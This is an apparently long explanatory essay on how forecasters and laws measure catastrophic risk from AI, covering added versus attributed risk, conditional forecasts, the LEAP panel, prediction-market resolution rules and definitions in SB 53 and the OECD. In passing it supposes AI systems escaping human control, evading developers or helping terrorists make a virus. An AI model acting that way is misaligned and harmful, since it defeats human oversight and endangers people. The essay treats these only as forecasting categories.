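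Estimating the probabilities is a bigger obstacle. Climate scientists can test their models against well over a century of temperature records and many observed heatwaves, and Otto and colleagues still had to correct an error of 3°C. AI forecasters have no past catastrophes to test a model against, and no model of governments, companies and AI systems rests on anything as well established as the physics of warm air, so even p1 is a guess.

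In both fields, it is hard to know what would have happened without the cause. As Shepherd points out, nobody can observe a present-day climate without warming, so scientists have to rely on physics or on earlier decades. AI forecasters have no comparable physics, and earlier decades are a poor substitute because weapons, alliances and biotechnology have changed along with AI. The attributable fraction is therefore very sensitive to the forecaster's guess about the risk without AI. If a forecaster puts the chance of nuclear war at 3% with AI and somewhere from 0.5% to 2.5% without it, the attributable fraction could be anywhere from 83% down to 17%.

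Averaging many guesses wouldn't necessarily help. Shepherd warns that the spread of results from different climate models doesn't measure uncertainty about the climate, because the models aren't a proper sample of the possibilities. Guesses about AI have the same problem if the forecasters have read the same few arguments.

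## How much risk AI adds to the total

A forecaster can estimate the probability of the same event with and without AI, as climate scientists do for heatwaves with and without warming. The added risk is the first probability minus the second. People need this figure to know whether less AI would make the world safer, but surveys rarely report it. They usually report the attributed risk, which is the probability of a catastrophe that counts as caused by AI. Some also report AI's share, which is the attributed risk divided by the probability of a catastrophe from any cause.

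All three are called "the risk from AI", but one can be positive while another is negative. Suppose that without AI, a catastrophe would happen in 60 of 1,000 equally likely futures. With AI, 40 of the 1,000 futures contain a catastrophe caused by AI, so the attributed risk is 4% in every row below. The rows differ only in how AI affects the other catastrophes.

| AI's effect on the 60 other catastrophes | Left over, not counted under AI | Total with AI | AI's share | Added risk |
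|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100 | 40% | 4 points |
| AI prevents 30 of them | 30 | 70 | 57% | 1 point |
| AI prevents 50 of them | 10 | 50 | 80% | −1 point |
| An AI catastrophe forestalls 20 of them | 40 | 80 | 50% | 2 points |
| AI sets off 20 more, which people count under other causes | 80 | 120 | 33% | 6 points |

In the third row, AI lowers the total risk from 6% to 5%, perhaps by providing better vaccines and more reliable warning of attacks. It also accounts for 80% of the remaining risk, the highest share in the table. Someone who read only the 80% would wrongly expect that getting rid of AI would remove most of the danger.

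The fourth row covers futures in which one disaster prevents a later one. For example, an AI catastrophe in 2040 might leave no states able to fight the nuclear war that would otherwise have come in 2080. That future adds nothing to the total risk by 2100, because a catastrophe happens either way, but it counts in full toward the risk AI adds by 2050. An estimate of the risk AI adds by a distant date can therefore leave out a real loss, in this case forty years of ordinary life for everyone the AI catastrophe killed.

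The last row is the case of AI as a risk factor, such as when AI speeds up a crisis between nuclear powers and respondents blame the weapons. In general,

added risk = attributed risk + leftover risk with AI − total risk without AI

A survey that asks only about catastrophes caused by AI gives the first of these terms and leaves readers to guess the other two.

### The panel's forecasts for the death of a tenth of humanity

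The ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, came closer than most surveys to measuring all of them. The panel estimated how likely it was that more than a tenth of humanity would die within five years. Panelists answered separately for slow AI progress by 2030, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and for rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the median expert in each scenario, along with the forecasts it published in September that assumed no scenario.

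| Catastrophe | Assumed AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related | Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI-related | None assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI-related | Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Any cause | None assumed | – | 4.2% | 10% |
| Any cause | Rapid | – | – | 15% |

The institute's main finding was that rapid progress multiplies the risk by about five. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but the factor for 2030 is more than twelve. The estimated risk under rapid progress averages about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about half that afterwards, so these experts seem to expect the danger to be greatest early on.

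The institute also divided each respondent's AI figure by the same person's figure for any cause, which avoids the distortion of dividing one median by another. The median share by 2100 was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. In 2022 the superforecasters' medians were 2.13% for AI and 9.05% for any cause, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament with the institute. Dividing the first by the second gives about 24%, although the people, date and method differ.

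The institute questions four AI models weekly. For 2050, their median forecast was 8.5% for a catastrophe of any origin and 6% for one caused by AI. Subtracting leaves 2.5% for other causes, compared with 2.2% for the experts who assumed no scenario. The models and experts therefore nearly agree about the risk from other causes but differ by a factor of three about the risk from AI, although the institute calls the two groups' questions only similar.

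### Entangled with everything

In their written reasons, the experts who gave AI a high share said it is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. They argued that a war in 2070 will involve AI in its planning and weapons, and that anyone who designs a pathogen will have used AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) takes a similar view, that AI adds a new risk and also changes how fast existing risks develop and how they interact. Experts who gave AI a lower share rejected the premise and treated the main dangers that don't involve AI as substantial risks in their own right.

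The entanglement argument supports a high share much better than it supports a high added risk. Any nuclear war in the 1980s would have involved computers, which by then were part of early warning and missile guidance. Computers' share of nuclear risk was therefore close to 100% under the entanglement argument. But the superpowers could already destroy each other before most of those computers existed, and removing the computers would not have removed the danger. If AI becomes just as common, its share will approach 100% whether it makes wars more frequent, less frequent or neither.

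It therefore matters which catastrophes the panel thought it was counting. The institute introduces the question as one about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", but reports the results as forecasts of an "AI-related" catastrophe, and its summary of the wave doesn't reproduce the question. A terrorist's virus that AI helped to design is plainly "AI-related" but arguably not "directly caused by AI". The stricter phrase is probably closer to the actual question, because the institute also uses "AI-related" for its AI models' forecasts, where AI has to be the proximate cause, so the term seems to be a convenient label.

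The reasons people gave suggest that some of them answered the looser question anyway. An expert who raises AI's share because they think every future disaster will involve AI in some way is no longer judging whether AI directly caused it. The median of 67% may therefore combine answers from two groups who expect similar disasters but classify them differently. In the earlier example of 1,000 futures, switching from a narrow to a broad reading raised the estimate from 1% to 6%.

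### An illustration of the added risk

Comparing total risk avoids this problem because total risk includes deaths from any cause. The institute's summary gives a figure for total risk under rapid progress but not under slow progress, so the calculation below is an illustration, not a survey result.

If AI's 2% were 30% of all catastrophic risk in the slow world, the total there would be 2% / 0.30, or about 6.7%. Then

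added risk ≈ 15% − 6.7% ≈ 8.3 percentage points

The attributed risk rises by almost the same amount, 8 points, from 2% to 10%. The leftover risk is 4.7% in the slow world and 5% in the rapid one. On these figures, the experts either don't expect faster AI progress to reduce other dangers much, or expect it to reduce some and worsen others by about as much. The share of "roughly 30%" is rounded, and if the true value were 25% or 35%, the added risk would be 7 or 9.3 points.

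A bigger weakness is that the calculation treats medians as if they were one person's beliefs. Suppose three experts put the total at 1%, 3% and 20% with slow progress, and at 2%, 15% and 21% with rapid progress. The medians are 3% and 15%, which suggests an added risk of 12 points, but two of the three experts believe it is 1 point. Experts on this panel disagree enough for that to matter. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts made up about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. The institute could resolve this by calculating the difference between each respondent's two totals and publishing the median, as it already does for the ratios.

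Comparing the two totals could show the effect of reaching advanced AI sooner, but not how much risk AI adds compared with a world without it. The slow-progress world also has AI, and some of its 6.7% is AI risk. The scenarios also describe progress only up to 2030. Slow progress until then could be followed by rapid progress in the 2040s, so some of what people fear from advanced AI is present in both worlds.

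The panel's median expert expected total losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Rapid progress therefore adds $24 billion, or 52%, to the forecast, and calculating this difference doesn't require deciding which frauds AI caused.

### Epidemics that people cause

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, collected the forecasts needed to calculate how much AI adds to the risk of a deadly epidemic. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 people. They then asked how the answer would change if large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) had certain abilities, and if governments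 and companies had certain safeguards in place.

The forecasts all concern the same event, and AI appears only in the conditions. An epidemic counts whether or not the people who caused it had help from a chatbot. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study gives these medians for the experts.

| What the experts assumed | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
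| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The virology result adds 1.2 percentage points to the risk, multiplying it by five. The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that the influenza ability adds (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). Under these safeguards, AI companies would keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules), and major economies would require firms that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers on the AI abilities.

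The 0.3% isn't quite the risk without the new ability, because an expert who assumes nothing still allows for some chance that AI will have it. If q is that chance, then

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × (risk without the ability)

If an expert matched the median answers and set q at 10%, they would put the risk without the ability at about 0.17%, so the ability would raise the risk ninefold instead of fivefold. The same expert couldn't set q above 20%, because the risk without the ability would then have to be negative.

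Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but it did so within months of the survey. By April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it performed as well as the top team. Whether the experts' estimate for 2028 should now be 1.5% depends on what they had in mind when they imagined AI passing the test.

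### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event once we learn that a condition holds. A causal estimate gives the probability of the event if somebody brings the condition about, changing nothing else. A falling barometer raises the conditional forecast of a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't make a storm more likely.

An expert in the epidemic study could treat the condition as evidence about AI progress in general. If AI passes a virology test in early 2026 that it was not expected to pass until the 2030s, then AI is advancing faster than expected and will probably have other dangerous abilities by 2028. That expert's 1.5% includes the risk from those abilities. Another expert might treat the condition as the only change and imagine the world of 2025 with a better virology assistant. That expert leaves out other dangerous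 abilities, but also vaccine researchers' use of the same assistant and any government reaction to it.

Either expert could reasonably answer 1.5%, but the two answers would support different decisions. Under the first reading, removing virology from a model's training wouldn't bring the risk back to 0.3%, because AI would still be progressing faster than expected. Under the second reading, it might. If AI passed the test early only because the test was easier than it looked, the first expert should raise the forecast by less than planned.

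The estimate for safeguards has the same problem. Governments that pass a screening law by 2028 may be unusually competent, and so likely to have fewer epidemics regardless of the law. Alternatively, they may have passed it after a frightening near miss, which is a reason to expect more epidemics. The study's title refers to the "efficacy" of safeguards, but the drop to 0.4% measures efficacy only if the experts ignored both possibilities.

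News can dominate the result, as this invented example about catastrophe by 2100 shows. Suppose governments are equally likely to cooperate on AI or race one another, and that rapid progress has a 20% chance if they cooperate and an 80% chance if they race.

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Governments cooperate | 2% | 4% |
| Governments race | 8% | 10% |

Rapid progress adds 2 percentage points to the risk whether or not governments race. But someone who learns that progress was rapid should also infer that governments probably raced, so the forecast given rapid progress is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.8%. Given slow progress, it is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 8% = 3.2%. The difference is 5.6 points, nearly three times the effect of progress itself. A policy that slowed AI without stopping the race would reduce the risk by only 2 points.

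The panel's cybercrime forecasts suggest that its experts may have treated rapid AI progress partly as evidence about the present. In May and June 2026, they forecast losses for that year of $25 billion if progress by 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. AI progress after 2026 can't cause fraud in 2026, so either the experts expected the two scenarios to diverge within months, or they took rapid progress by 2030 as a sign that criminals already had better tools than anyone had noticed.

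The condition can also lower the forecast for dangers unrelated to AI. A nuclear war in 2028 would probably stop rapid AI progress, so assuming rapid progress by 2030 nearly rules out such a war, even though AI did nothing to prevent it. But the panel's reasons were partly causal. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. The fivefold increase probably reflects both kinds of reasoning, in proportions that can't be determined from the survey.

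In other studies, the condition is only evidence about the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events before 2030 that would most change people's minds about existential catastrophe from AI. For both sceptics and worried participants, one of the most informative was whether their own peers would change their minds. AI doesn't become any safer when forecasters change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the likelier explanation is that participants would infer that their peers had learned something surprising.

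A follow-up on biological risk asked for forecasts conditional on the result of an experiment. The company Active Site had run a randomised trial of how access to LLMs affects people's laboratory skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. They also predicted that the chance would be twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. That higher estimate would reflect new evidence about how dangerous people already were, rather than any danger added by the trial.

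The Forecasting Research Institute now collects such forecasts automatically in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). AI models predict the highest score any AI will have on a capabilities index in March 2027, then forecast the risk if the score turns out higher or lower. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own predictions, the forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. *AIRO* presents these forecasts as a way to study how capabilities and policies "shape" catastrophic risk. But a high score in 2027 may raise the forecasts mostly because of what it implies about AI in 2029, and holding one model back would do little to change that.

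Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. His own example shows how easily a conditional probability can be confused with a causal effect. He begins with "if the Democrats win the next election" and then asks how that will "affect" the chance of a stock market crash. A weakening economy could both help the Democrats win and cause a crash, in which case their victory would predict the crash without affecting it.

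A question can reduce the confusion by specifying how the condition comes about. "Suppose AI progress is rapid by 2030" could become "suppose a researcher stumbles on a much more efficient training method in January 2027, with every law, company and government as it was the day before". Respondents could then infer very little about governments from the condition, but could still consider how people would react afterwards. But they would have to imagine a less likely world, and those who find that hard may answer the original question instead.

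## Rules for deciding whether an event counts

Nobody can score a forecast until someone has decided whether the event happened. For an AI catastrophe, the resolution criteria need to specify what kind of event counts, how large it must be, what part AI must have played, which sources to use, who decides unclear cases and when the deadline is.

Rules for deciding whether an event counts can need a lot of detail. In the 2024 debate between AI sceptics and people worried about AI, one question was whether global output would, in some year up to 2070, exceed 115% of its previous record. The World Bank supplies the figures, and a panel of experts decides if it has none. Output on other planets counts, but output from AI systems outside human control doesn't. If humanity has died out, the judge must assume that one person of working age is still alive and makes a single product of almost no value.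 Without that rule, world output after extinction would be undefined, and forecasters would have to guess what the judge would do.

### Forecasting the judge

When the criteria are vague, a careful forecaster has to predict the judge as well as the world. For any event E,

P(judge says yes) = P(E) × P(judge says yes if E) + P(not E) × P(judge says yes if not E)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes a disaster. If it does, she expects the judge to recognise AI's part only 60% of the time, and if it doesn't, she sees a 1% chance that the judge wrongly blames AI. She should answer 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 6.9%. Another forecaster who also thinks the chance of an AI disaster is 10%, but trusts the judge completely, should answer 10%.

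In the play-money market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, one trader suggested that the faulty CrowdStrike software update, which crashed computers around the world in 2024, might count if ChatGPT or a similar system had written the bug. The market's creator was reluctant to blame AI for code that a person had reviewed, edited and submitted. The creator also planned to cancel the bets for any year with only borderline incidents. A trader objected that this would take away profits people had already made, and that ambiguous events should lead to partial payouts.

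Some question writers name the judge in advance. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" to make subjective decisions when a question has no other source. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about warning signs of extinction from AI, then turned the signs into forecasting questions. One sign was the arrival of AI that meets Joseph Carlsmith's definition of planning and understanding its strategic position. The question resolves as yes if Carlsmith says by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident such a system exists. This is easy to check, but forecasters also have to predict how cautious Carlsmith will be.

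Numerical thresholds leave less to a judge's discretion, but they can exclude events the question was meant to capture and include events it wasn't. One interviewee worried about an incident in which AI took away many people's control over their own destiny and the response was weak. The finished question lists five ways this could happen by 2030. Two of them are AI systems keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election in a liberal democracy, and AI systems restricting the movements of more than 3% of a country's residents for at least three months. Under these rules, an election in which AI shut out 4% of voting-age citizens wouldn't count, but a travel ban during an epidemic might count if officials used an AI system to enforce it.

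Precise criteria can also surprise people who remember only the gist of a question. In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count, because the criterion covers only restrictions on a release and Anthropic had already released the models.

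Anyone who had predicted that a government would soon cut off access to a leading model was right about what happened but got no credit. Still, the ruling follows the wording, and there is a real distinction between regulating how people use a product and regulating whether a company may publish it. Some panel members had expected a long wait because governments usually do the former, and the directive fits that pattern.

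The institute said it would watch the next case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had initially limited that model's release at the government's request. This happened at the right stage, but it isn't clear that a request counts as a restriction.

### Multiplying the Metaculus questions

One can estimate the chance that AI nearly wipes out humanity by multiplying the answers to three linked Metaculus questions. The first, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), concerns a fall of that size within any five years. The other two, from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, concern whether such a catastrophe would be due to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode" and whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more.

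| Question | Probability | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Population falls by at least 10% within five years, by 2100 | 35% | 398 |
| If so, the cause is an AI failure-mode | 30%, later 25% | 384, later 468 |
| If so, the population falls by at least 95% | 22% | At least 241 |
| Humans go extinct by 2100, from any cause | 1% | About 1,800 |
| If the population falls below 400 million by 2100, extinction follows within 20 years | 22% | 44 |

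The 35% and the 22% in the third row both date from August 2025 or soon after. The exact figure for the second question at that time is uncertain, but using 30% gives

0.35 × 0.30 × 0.22 ≈ 2.3%

and using 25% gives 1.9%. The values need to come from about the same time because forecasts on the site can change greatly. When the third question had 241 forecasters, it stood at 45% on Metaculus, and combining that older figure with 35% and 30% would give 4.7%.

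Forecasters seem to give AI about a 2% chance of killing nearly everyone. Yet on *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), they put extinction from all causes at only 1%. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* treats an earlier, wider gap as a sign that Metaculus forecasts are inconsistent. The extinction question then stood at 0.3%, while the Ragnarök questions implied a 12.16% chance that some catastrophe would kill 95% of humanity. Giving more weight to forecasters with good records reduced the implied chance of such a catastrophe to 3.66%.

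But a 95% fall in population would leave about 400 million people alive, so it is a much broader event than extinction and should be more probable. The 2025 figures are consistent if no more than about half of these falls end in extinction by 2100. Forecasters on the last question in the table put the chance of extinction after such a fall at 22%. Applying that to AI gives a 0.4% to 0.5% chance of extinction from AI, well below the 1% for all causes.

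The deadlines differ too. The Ragnarök questions allow 25 years for the population to fall by 95%, so a catastrophe that begins in 2095 could reach that threshold after the extinction question has closed.

The older figures are harder to defend. Someone who believes both 0.3% and 12.16% must think that at most one near-extinction in 40 ends in extinction. That is far below 22%, though it is logically possible, and the tournament forecasters who thought the last survivors would be extremely hard to reach might agree with it. If the weighted 3.66% replaces 12.16%, the limit rises to about one in 12, which is still low. The gap suggests that something was wrong with the forecasts, but it doesn't prove that they contradict each other.

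The figures may conflict because different people answered different questions. The extinction question has about 40 times as many forecasters as the question about extinction after the population falls below 400 million. A related question, on whether a global catastrophe would be due to "other risks", had 30 forecasters on Metaculus. If worried people seek out the detailed questions and everybody else answers only the famous one, the figures could conflict even if each forecaster were consistent. A few people can also move the result in a small group. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* quotes a forecaster called Linch, who thought a single comment had arguably changed the community's estimates by about 10%.

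The word "failure-mode" adds further uncertainty. An AI system that pursues the wrong goal has clearly failed, but one that designs a virus for a terrorist has arguably worked as its user intended. A forecaster who expects mostly the second kind of catastrophe could therefore reasonably answer the cause question with a low number.

### One attack under four definitions

Other question writers have defined the causal clause in more detail. McCaslin and colleagues use the definition from the 2022 tournament, in which AI must be the direct or proximate cause of the deaths. They explain that this includes events that would have been impossible or extremely unlikely "but for" the substantial involvement of AI within the previous year. This explanation removes much of the ambiguity of "proximate cause" because it counts disasters that people cause with AI's help.

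In the 2024 debate, an existential catastrophe counts as caused by AI if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believe it would not have happened without developments in AI after 2022. The researchers all work for the project's funder, half on global health and half on long-term risks. In the two examples given for a related question about smaller disasters, a terrorist's biological weapon would count if advanced AI had made it much more dangerous, but the use of AI drones in the war in Ukraine would not, since similar violence could plausibly have happened without AI.

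Manifold Markets' *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* has a much narrower rule. It excludes deaths from human decisions in which AI is merely a tool or assistant, and gives war as an example. The AI system's actions must also be unexpected, and the event doesn't count if the system's operators knew of the risk and ignored it.

The creator of the market on $1 billion of losses counts an incident only if it results directly from AI's decisions, actions or output and would not have happened without AI. A disaster counts if a person tells an AI system to cause it and leaves the details to the system, but not if the AI is only a research assistant.

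Suppose terrorists get help from a chatbot to make a deadly virus, and enough people die to pass every death threshold. The table shows how changing one detail of the attack affects whether it counts. For the 2024 debate, the table assumes the panel agrees about what would have happened without AI.

| What happens | 2022 tournament | 2024 debate | Rogue-AI market | $1 billion market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
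| The terrorists could not have made the virus without AI, and release it within months | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| The same, but they release it two years after getting AI's help | Probably not | Yes | No | Unclear |
| AI saves them time, but they could have used a manual | No | No | No | No |
| They tell an AI system to cause a disaster they could not cause themselves, and it does the rest | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

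The two unclear results come from the creator's comments. When asked about terrorists who use ChatGPT to build a bomb, the creator said the attack would count if ChatGPT invented a new kind of bomb with a much bigger explosion, but not if it helped them build an ordinary one. By that reasoning, an attack with a virus the terrorists could not otherwise have made should count, but it shouldn't count under the rule about research assistants.

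In the earlier example of 1,000 futures, the tournament's definition would cover all 45 catastrophes that would not have happened without AI, provided AI's part in them was recent and substantial. The rogue-AI market's rule would cover at most the 10 in which AI acts alone, and it might exclude even those, although they are the kind of disaster the market's title describes. AI companies have publicly warned for years that their systems could escape human control, so if one did, a strict judge could decide that the event doesn't count because its operators knew of the risk and ignored it.

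Despite this narrow wording, the market's traders gave a 78% chance that a rogue AI would kill at least a million people by 2100. But only eight people appear to have traded, so the estimate reflects little more than their opinions.

The 2024 debate also shows how hard it is to write criteria for outcomes that people survive. The organisers first wanted a definition close to Toby Ord's, but they couldn't find satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia or for the loss of humanity's long-term potential. They settled on extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stays below a million, or yearly world output stays below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Nobody could confirm such a collapse for about a million years. The worried participants therefore forecast an event that excluded a permanent dictatorship, although the organisers' worried advisers thought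 the definition covered enough of what mattered.

### Deciding by vote

A panel can settle cases that no written rule foresees, but the size of the majority it needs changes the odds. Suppose 85% of the researchers who might serve on a panel would blame AI for a certain catastrophe, and the organisers draw ten of them at random. To exceed 80%, at least nine of the ten must blame AI, and the chance of that is

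10 × 0.85⁹ × 0.15 + 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 54%

A simple majority would blame AI about 99% of the time. So when the panel's threshold is above 80%, a forecaster should give a noticeably lower estimate for any catastrophe whose cause people might dispute. The high threshold protects against blaming AI on weak evidence, but it also means that a divided panel counts as a "no".

LEAP asked people to predict how its panel would vote in 2030 on whether AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute at first reported the expected vote shares as probabilities.

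Bouchard illustrated the problem with a question about what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, has erupted again. Almost all of them will agree on whether it has, so a person's answer to the question can be very different from their probability of an eruption. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might answer 100%, and someone who thinks it is 49% likely might answer 0%.

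Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the report, defended the method as "intersubjective resolution", which uses a group's later judgement in place of an objective fact. This lets researchers reward accurate forecasts about things that are hard to measure, such as the general level of AI progress. Murphy agreed that the results needed clearer wording, and the corrected report states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

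Both sides had a point. If a forecaster averages all the vote shares that seem possible, weighted by their probabilities, then

expected share = P(a randomly chosen panellist will choose "rapid")

So 23% can be read as the probability that a randomly chosen panel member votes "rapid". This is consistent with a 23% chance that the whole panel chooses "rapid", and also with certainty that 23% of the panel will. The chance that at least half the panel chooses "rapid" could be anywhere from zero to 46%. If the forecaster instead gives the share that seems most likely, as in the volcano example, 23% can't be read as the probability of one person's vote either.

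Votes about AI progress also depend on how people judge current AI. According to Murphy, some panel members thought AI had already reached the slow scenario when they took the survey in 2025, while critics such as Bouchard thought that scenario described a great deal of progress. A forecaster therefore has to predict both what AI will be able to do in 2030 and how generously the panel will interpret the scenarios then.

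### Why a correct forecast of extinction earns nothing

If a question is about extinction, no judge will be left to declare a "yes" and no forecaster will be left to collect. Suppose a platform gives a reward R(q) to someone who answers q, provided humanity survives. For a person whose real estimate of extinction is p,

expected reward = (1 − p) × R(q) + p × 0

Forecasters can collect a reward on a question about human extinction only if the answer is "no", and any sensible scoring rule then gives the highest reward to the person who answered 0%. Answering 0% therefore maximises the expected reward whether the probability of extinction is 1% or 90%. Similarly, a betting-market share that pays only if everyone dies is worthless to its owner, so its price should be close to zero even if traders expect extinction.

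This problem is much smaller for a question about the death of a tenth of humanity, because most forecasters would survive to collect their rewards. Platforms may therefore record too low a probability of extinction relative to catastrophe, for a reason unrelated to what forecasters believe about AI.

*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reports Linch's observation that people have joked about answering low for this reason. For distant deadlines, the temptation to do this is tiny. One forecaster estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus will exist in 2100, a 1% chance that an adult user will be alive then, and a 15% chance that this user will still care about the points. Together these give roughly one chance in 10,000 that the reward will matter, so almost any wish to be accurate should outweigh the temptation. The same calculation means that forecasters also gain almost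 nothing from being accurate on distant questions. The temptation is stronger when the deadline is five or ten years away.

Many people ignore the incentive to give low probabilities of extinction. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities), 70 forecasters gave a median of 1% but a mean of 13.2%, so some must have given very high answers for which they could never receive credit.

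Researchers have tried several substitutes for waiting for outcomes, including the reciprocal scoring used in the 2022 tournament, which rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. This method measures how well people know other forecasters. Hadshar reports that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting fellow superforecasters, while the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so familiarity could explain their advantage.

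Participants with high reciprocal scores, meaning they predicted other people's forecasts well, also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. That would be a reason to trust low estimates if reciprocal scores track accuracy over many decades. They do seem to track accuracy on short-range questions, but there is too little evidence about long-range ones. Participants who were very worried about AI tended to overestimate other people's forecasts, which would have lowered their scores even if they were right about the danger.

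McCaslin and colleagues looked instead for nearer-term events that would change people's minds about extinction. For each event, they measured how much learning whether it happened would be expected to reduce a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction by 2100. This depends on both how likely the event is and how much it would change the forecast, so an alarming event that will almost certainly not happen is uninformative on average. For eight superforecasters, the best question concerned AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response. Its answer would be expected to remove 6.34% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions on existing platforms.

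The study supports asking better questions, though it included only eight people. Even the best question would leave about 94% of the uncertainty in place. Someone could correctly forecast every event the questions ask about and still be badly wrong about extinction. The measure also depends on what people expect to learn, so a forecaster with a mistaken theory of AI risk may choose uninformative warning signs.

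Manifold Markets' *If humanity survives to 2100* would be resolved by a poll that year. Its creator plans to ask philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences what probability people should have given in 2023 to AI causing extinction, or a worse fate, before 2075. Traders put the answer at 38%, and one asked what would happen if the creator had died by 2100. The question can resolve to a high probability, because survivors might decide that humanity was lucky. But it would measure the opinion of people who know that humanity survived, and some of them may take that as proof that the danger was small.

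### Rules for real harms

Laws and regulations need causal clauses that companies and officials can apply without waiting for a forecasting question to close. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. Its death threshold is almost the same as LEAP's, but its property damage threshold is a hundred times lower and it also counts serious injuries, so it is considerably easier to meet.

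The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The terrorists' virus would therefore count, even though people decided to release it. It would not count if the chatbot only repeated information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. A nuclear war that AI helped to speed up might fit none of these three descriptions.

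The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted an event only if a model had "caused or materially enabled" the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in it, and the person's conduct had to be foreseeable and preventable. An attack that killed 75 people and injured nobody would have met California's threshold but not this one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

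The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wants to record harms of every size. Its 2024 definition of an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The harm can be an injury to one person, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. All four versions of the terrorist attack would probably count, including the one in which AI only saved time. This breadth helps people notice new kinds of harm, but a forecasting question that included the word "indirectly" would leave the judge to decide how long a causal chain may be.

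In 2021 the US road-safety regulator ordered companies to report serious crashes, whatever the cause, if a driver-assistance or automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. It kept the 30-second rule when it revised the order in 2025. A company can't leave out a crash because the system switched off just before impact. The rule also covers a crash in which another driver hits the car from behind at a red light. Investigators can decide afterwards which crashes the system caused.

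A similar rule for AI catastrophes might count any war in which an AI system advised commanders during the day before the first strike. The judge would not need to know what the commanders would have done without the system, so historians who disagreed about whether AI had caused a war could still agree on whether the war counted. The judge would need records of which systems were running, and those might not survive the war. The rule would also count every war once every army used such systems.

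## How much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from definitions

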